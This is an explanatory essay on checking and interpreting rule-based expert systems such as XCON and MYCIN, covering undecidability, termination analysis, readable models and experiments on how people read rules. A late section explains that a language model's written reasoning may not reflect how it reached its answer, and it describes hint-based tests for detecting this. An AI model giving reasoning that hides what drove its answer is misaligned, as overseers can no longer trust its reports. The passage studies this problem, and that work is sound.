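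The bound also holds only if the test cases are a random sample of those the program will face, the experts notice every error, and the program stays the same throughout. XCON's 50 orders do not meet the last condition, because McDermott corrected the rules between batches. Even a valid bound would soon have stopped applying at Digital, where about half the rules changed every year and customers kept ordering new kinds of equipment.

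A low error rate may also be the wrong goal. Preece notes that some requirements concern what a system must never do. For example, a program that plans how to load vehicles must never produce a dangerously unbalanced load. A rare combination of rules could produce one, and could easily be missed by 50 test cases, or by 3,000. Testers can look for such combinations by choosing cases that exercise rarely used rules. But the test generator in the Savoie study covered at most 46 percent of the rules, because its users limited it to save computing time.

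### What no checker can decide

Some questions about a rule base cannot be answered by any general procedure, however much time is available. Davis and King trace rule-based systems to the logician Emil Post, who proposed them in 1943 as a general mechanism for computation. A language with rules that can add and change facts without limit can express any computation that any other programming language can. Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop therefore applies to such a language too.

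The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether any rule base, run on any starting facts, would stop. A programmer could use it to build a rule base called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a rule base as its starting facts and uses the checker to find out whether that rule base would stop if given its own text. Contrary then runs forever if that rule base would stop, and stops if it would not.

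When Contrary is given its own text as input, it runs forever if the checker's answer is "stops", and it stops if the answer is "runs forever". The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

Many other questions about rule bases are as hard as the halting problem. In XCON, for example, each context had a rule that applied only when no other rule matched. To determine whether that rule would ever apply, a checker would have to determine whether the other rules would ever finish. A procedure that could do this for every possible rule base would also solve the halting problem.

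The result does not rule out proving that a particular rule base always stops. It also assumes unlimited memory, whereas a real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle a checker could go through them all. In practice there can be far too many to check. XCON's working memory held about 500 facts on average, and 500 facts that can each be present or absent allow about 10<sup>150</sup> states.

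### What restricted rules can guarantee

Programs can check rules conclusively if the rules are simple enough. *Logical Testing for Rule-Base Management* (Glover and Greenberg, 1988) describes a method for rule bases in which every rule has the form "if A, then B". It detects contradictions and loops in time proportional to the size of the rule base. The method looks for an ordering of the statements in which each comes before anything it implies. If no such ordering exists, the rules contain a loop.

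For more powerful languages, a checker can use a test that is safe but incomplete, meaning that a rule base that passes is guaranteed to have the property being checked, but one that fails may have it too. Alexander Aiken, Jennifer Widom and Joseph Hellerstein developed such tests in the 1990s for *active databases*, in which rules respond automatically to changes in the data. The need was similar to XCON's. *Handling Termination in a Logical Language for Active Rules* quotes their warning that rule processing "can become a nightmare for the database rule programmer".

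The test for stopping uses a diagram with an arrow from rule A to rule B whenever A's action could trigger B. A run that never stopped would follow arrows forever and, because there are only finitely many rules, would eventually return to one it had already visited. If the arrows form no loops, every run must therefore stop. If there is a loop, the rules may still stop, for example because each trip around it reduces a number that cannot go below zero, but a person has to examine the loop and find such a reason.

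Programmers can also check whether the order of the rules affects the final result. Two rules *commute* if applying them in either order has the same effect. A cautious check is that neither rule can trigger or disable the other, or change data that the other reads or changes. If every pair of rules passes and every run stops, the final state of the database will be the same whatever order the engine chooses. If a pair fails, the programmer can rewrite one of the rules or specify which should go first, then run the analysis again.

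XCON's Supply-2 and Supply-7 would fail this check, because whichever goes first prevents the other from applying. A maintainer could at least have learned from the analysis that their order matters. XCON would probably also have failed the test for stopping. It routinely finished its orders, but it kept returning to the same contexts, so its arrows almost certainly formed loops.

A more flexible approach is to try to prove that a particular system has a desired property. Waldinger and Stickel (1992), in *Proving Properties Of Rule-Based Systems*, translate the rules, the workings of the rule language and facts about the subject into logical axioms. They then state a conjecture, such as that the system always stops or never reaches a certain state, and try to deduce it from the axioms. If the deduction succeeds, it covers every case the axioms describe. But somebody first has to state the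 property precisely, and Preece found few documented examples of developers using proofs to check that a system did what its users needed. Developers of expert systems often begin without a precise statement of the task, and Digital still lacked a complete one for XCON after years of daily use.

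## Do people understand a program better because it is made of rules?

People can prove that a rule base has a certain property without understanding how the program works. The builders of MYCIN and XCON based their opinions about how well people could follow rules mostly on experience with their own programs. Machine learning researchers took up the question again in the 2010s. Their programs learned from data instead of using rules supplied by experts, and many of the most accurate were neural networks, which store what they learn as a large set of numerical weights. Some researchers argued that important decisions call for rules or other models that people can read, while others doubted that large sets of rules are easy to understand.

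### The case for readable models

In machine learning, a *black box* is a model that is too complicated for people to understand or that its owner keeps secret. A common way to explain one is to fit a second, simpler model that imitates its predictions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that people should use a readable model from the start, because the second model cannot imitate the black box perfectly. If it could, nobody would need the black box. If the two models agree on 90 percent of cases, the explanation is wrong for the other 10 percent.

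Even when the predictions agree, the two models may reach them differently. COMPAS is a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a model to COMPAS that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thought this conclusion did not follow. Race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can nearly match the predictions of one that does not.

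Her alternative to COMPAS is a list of three rules, which a program called CORELS learned from data on Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.

If no rule applies, the list predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. A long form also gives people more chances to make mistakes. If they enter 1 percent of items wrongly, about 73 percent of forms with 130 items will contain at least one error.

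CORELS keeps its lists short by looking for the one that minimizes

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The number λ is the smallest reduction in the error rate that justifies adding a rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. Rudin says that older methods, which add conditions one at a time, might use 200 conditions where 5 would be just as accurate.

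She also expects that short, accurate models often exist, because many different models usually fit a limited set of data about equally well, and a large collection of good models probably includes a simple one. She had not yet found an important application that needed a black box. However, a 2025 survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, finds that larger decision trees are generally more accurate than smaller ones, especially on complex tasks.

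This argument for short lists of rules does not carry over easily to XCON. CORELS made yes-or-no predictions from noisy data, where many models do about equally well. XCON had to find a place for every part of a computer while respecting technical limits such as cable length, and there is no reason to think that five rules could have replaced its 6,200.

### When is a rule base too long to follow?

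Two years before Rudin, Lipton had argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that no type of model, including rule-based systems, is interpretable by nature. He thought that "unwieldy rule lists" could be less transparent than a compact neural network. This goes further than saying the two are equally hard to follow, and it is plainly true if the network is small enough. The 2019 survey also called *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* gives the example of a perceptron, a network with a single unit. To work out its answer, a person multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above a threshold. With five inputs, this takes a minute on paper.

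Lipton also pointed out that the size of a model can be very different from the work needed to follow one case. A decision tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions can contain 1,023 questions, but any one case requires answering only ten. XCON did not have this advantage, since an average order in 1980 already took about 850 rule applications, not counting those that only printed results.

Rudin uses a similar idea to defend some large models. Suppose a bank's program has hundreds of rules, each of which is enough to refuse a loan. The bank can show a rejected applicant just one of them, such as a rule that refuses anyone with a recent missed payment and a high percentage of delinquent accounts. The applicant doesn't need to read the others, because none of them can reverse the refusal. By contrast, an engineer who saw that XCON's rule Supply-2 matched could not conclude that XCON would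 install a power supply alone, because Supply-7 might take precedence.

### When one rule does not explain the answer

Rules learned from data often have the same problem. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives an artificial example with two rules. One predicts 1 for anyone who has a size of 140 and a salary, and the other predicts 0 for anyone with a size over 120 and a weight under 85. A person with a size of 140, a weight of 80 and a salary satisfies both, so the program needs some way to choose between them. Someone who sees only one of the rules cannot tell what the program will predict.

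If rules with different predictions can never apply at the same time, the conditions of any rule that applies are enough to guarantee the answer. If the rules also contain no redundant conditions, a person can read off a minimal explanation directly. Without these properties, finding a minimal explanation can be hard even for a computer.

Siala and colleagues checked how often popular tools produce rules that conflict. Rule sets learned with the tool Orange had an average of 175 rules, and about half of all pairs of rules with different predictions could apply to the same case. For another tool, Boomer, the figure was 99 percent, but Boomer combines overlapping rules on purpose to improve accuracy. Decision trees avoid such conflicts because each case follows a single path, but many trees had redundant conditions. In classification trees from the scikit-learn library, about a third of the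 conditions were redundant on average, meaning that deleting any one of them would not change a prediction.

Some simple ideas also become complicated when a program has to express them as rules. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a decision tree that has to learn whether one number is greater than another. An ordinary tree can compare a number only with a fixed threshold, so it has to approximate the comparison in many small steps. Suppose it has to decide whether a person's income exceeds their spending, and both range from 0 to 100. One rule might answer yes for incomes from 0 to 4 if spending is below 2, the next for incomes from 4 to 8 if spending is below 6, and so on. If all combinations are equally common, 25 such rules still get 1 percent of cases wrong, and reducing that to 0.1 percent takes 250 rules. Each rule is easy to read, but a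 person could read all 250 without noticing that they compare income with spending. An expert writing rules by hand can state the comparison directly.

Researchers still disagreed in 2025 and 2026 about whether rules are interpretable by nature. The 2025 survey calls methods that use symbolic rules "inherently explainable" because such rules are easy to understand. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* treats interpretability as something a tree's designers have to ensure, for instance by using a method that finds the smallest tree for the task. The results of Siala and colleagues favor this more cautious view. They also show that designers need to control more than size, because even two short rules can conflict.

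### Experiments on reading rules

Lipton and Rudin argued largely from what they knew about models, whereas researchers at Harvard and Google tested how people cope with rules of different lengths. In the earlier study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), participants read rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. One rule might be that the alien is sad on a rainy weekend, and another that a sad alien wants either spices or both vegetables and candy. Given the rules, a recommendation and some facts about the alien, participants had to judge whether the recommendation followed.

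*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) added two tasks. Participants worked out a recommendation themselves in one task, and in the other they determined whether changing one fact would change whether the recommendation suited the alien. Both studies recruited people online, told them to put accuracy before speed, and excluded most of the data from people who failed practice questions.

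| | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants recruited | 600 | 900 |
| Participants included in the analysis | 452 | 367 |
| Lines in the rule set, in the experiments on length | 2, 6 or 10 | 2, 5 or 10 |
| Extra time per added line | 3.3 to 3.8 seconds | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| Extra time per new concept | 4.6 to 8.4 seconds | 5.9 to 6.0 seconds |
| Effect of more lines on accuracy | slight decrease | no significant effect |

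The ranges cover the food and medical versions. In the later study, added lines had a statistically significant effect on time in only one of the two versions.

A "new concept" was a combination of facts that the rules used more than once. For example, an alien was "windy" if it was coughing or checking the news. Participants took 8 to 15 seconds longer when the concept had a name and a line of its own than when the rules spelled it out each time. This surprised the researchers, who had expected names to help. But participants saw each concept only briefly, whereas a physician who reads MYCIN's rules already knows what Enterobacteriaceae are.

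Questions about the effect of changing the facts were the hardest. In Lage and colleagues' experiment on length, the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth to a quarter of those for questions that asked participants to work out a recommendation, and participants took 14 to 21 seconds longer. They probably had to work through the rules for the original facts before considering the change.

Longer rule sets may affect accuracy more than these results suggest. Lage and colleagues excluded 59 percent of the people they recruited, mostly because of their answers to the practice questions, so those who remained were relatively good at the task. They could also take as long as they needed. In pilot studies, time pressure made people much less accurate.

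### Rules compared with weights

The alien experiments compared rule sets with one another, so they cannot show whether rules are easier to understand than other models. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) made that comparison in *Rules or Weights?*, with 340 people and 27,600 trials. Participants predicted how a small neural network would classify a wine or a mushroom from six attributes. One group had a decision tree that approximated the network, another had a list of weights to multiply by the attributes and add up, and a third had both.

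Neither form was better overall. Weights helped most with wine, whose attributes had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with mushrooms, whose attributes did not. Participants made some predictions from memory, and they were significantly less accurate when recalling a tree than when reading it. They did not have this difficulty with weights. In a preliminary study of 24 students, some forgot which attribute came next in the tree or compared a value with the wrong threshold. As in the alien experiments, participants did worse when they had to find a change that would alter the answer.

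Earlier comparisons also conflicted. Bin Rawshan and colleagues cite one study in which rules helped people predict a model's answers more precisely and with less effort, and another in which weights helped more. Their own participants were learning about a neural network through an approximation, so the results do not directly show how well people understand a program actually made of rules. Still, the better format depended on the subject, which is evidence against a general advantage for rules.

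The difficulty with recall would have mattered to Digital's engineers. They could look up any XCON rule, but to see that a change might disturb a rule in another context, they had to remember that the other rule existed or have a way to search for it.

### From ten rules to thousands

The longest rule sets in the experiments on length had ten lines, while XCON eventually had 6,200 rules. If each rule took 1 to 4 seconds to read, as each line did in the experiments, reading them all once would take roughly 2 to 7 hours. The engine has to compare the rules with the facts on every cycle.

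Nobody would work through XCON that way, because its contexts excluded most rules at any one time. In 1980 a context had about eight rules on average, within the range the experiments covered, so the results may give some idea of how well a person could choose the next rule within one context. Choosing would still be harder in XCON, because its rules were more complicated and the person would also have to apply the special-case strategy.

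The results are a much poorer guide to a whole run. In the experiments, the facts stayed the same and participants needed only a few steps to reach an answer, whereas each rule in XCON could change the facts for the next. A person who picked the right rule 99 percent of the time would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting 850 choices in a row right. Some mistakes would not affect the final configuration, since XCON could often do two things in either order, but a mistake that did affect it could make all the later steps wrong.

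The studies also did not test whether people could predict the effect of editing a rule, which is what maintainers most need to know. The closest task involved changing a fact, and participants found it the hardest even with ten lines or fewer. This makes it doubtful that people could predict the effect of editing one rule among thousands just by reading, but it does not show how well engineers with years of experience, test cases and good tools would do.

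### Traces and the reasoning that language models write

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. The result may look like MYCIN's reply to HOW, since both list steps in ordinary English. But MYCIN's reply came from the engine's record of the rules it had applied, and a rule could affect a conclusion only if the engine applied it. A language model generates its reasoning as text, with the same network that generates its answer. The text can influence the answer because the model takes it as input, but the network may also rely on something the text leaves out, or write a step that has no effect on the answer.

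Lipton described a related problem in 2016. Researchers had trained one model to choose actions and another to explain the strategy. The second learned to imitate human players' explanations, so its own could be plausible without describing what the first model was doing. A language model that has learned from human explanations may also give plausible explanations that don't describe how it reached its answer, even though a single model produces both.

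A researcher can look for such mismatches by altering a step in the written reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes, or by adding a hint to the question. If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning does not mention it, the reasoning is incomplete.

Written reasoning can, however, include the kind of justification that MYCIN lacked, such as the reason for not giving tetracycline to a young child. The explanation may be correct and useful to a physician even if it played no part in producing the advice. But a programmer trying to find out why the model gave bad advice needs to know whether the explanation affected that advice.

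### MYCIN as a precedent

Rudin mentions expert systems only briefly, and accurately describes them as logical models that people had crafted by hand since the 1970s. She also wants learned models to look as if a person had made them, by which she means short and readable. But people wrote XCON's thousands of rules by hand, and its maintainers still had trouble working out what some of them were for.

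MYCIN has a larger role in Darlington's *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems* (2008), which calls for more attention to explanation in medical programs. Darlington correctly describes MYCIN's rule trace and its lack of explicit strategy and justifications. But his abstract dates the development of MYCIN and its derivatives to the mid-1980s; active research on MYCIN ended in 1978. He also writes that certainty factors let users understand how likely the advice was to be right, but certainty factors were not probabilities. He cites the Stanford survey as finding that explanation was physicians' most important requirement, but the survey never made them choose between requirements.

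Darlington also reports later research on who uses explanations. Experts tended to prefer rule traces, and were more likely than other users to consult explanations when they disagreed with the program or wanted to explore another diagnosis. Non-experts were more likely to use explanations to learn. Justifications did the most to improve users' attitudes toward the advice. These findings fit the experience with MYCIN, whose traces helped Davis's expert find a missing rule but did little for Clancey's students.

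According to Darlington, people are more likely to follow a program's advice if the advice comes with an explanation. Whether that is a benefit depends on the advice. Lage and colleagues cite a study of clinical programs in which overly detailed explanations increased users' trust but also made them rely on the programs too much.
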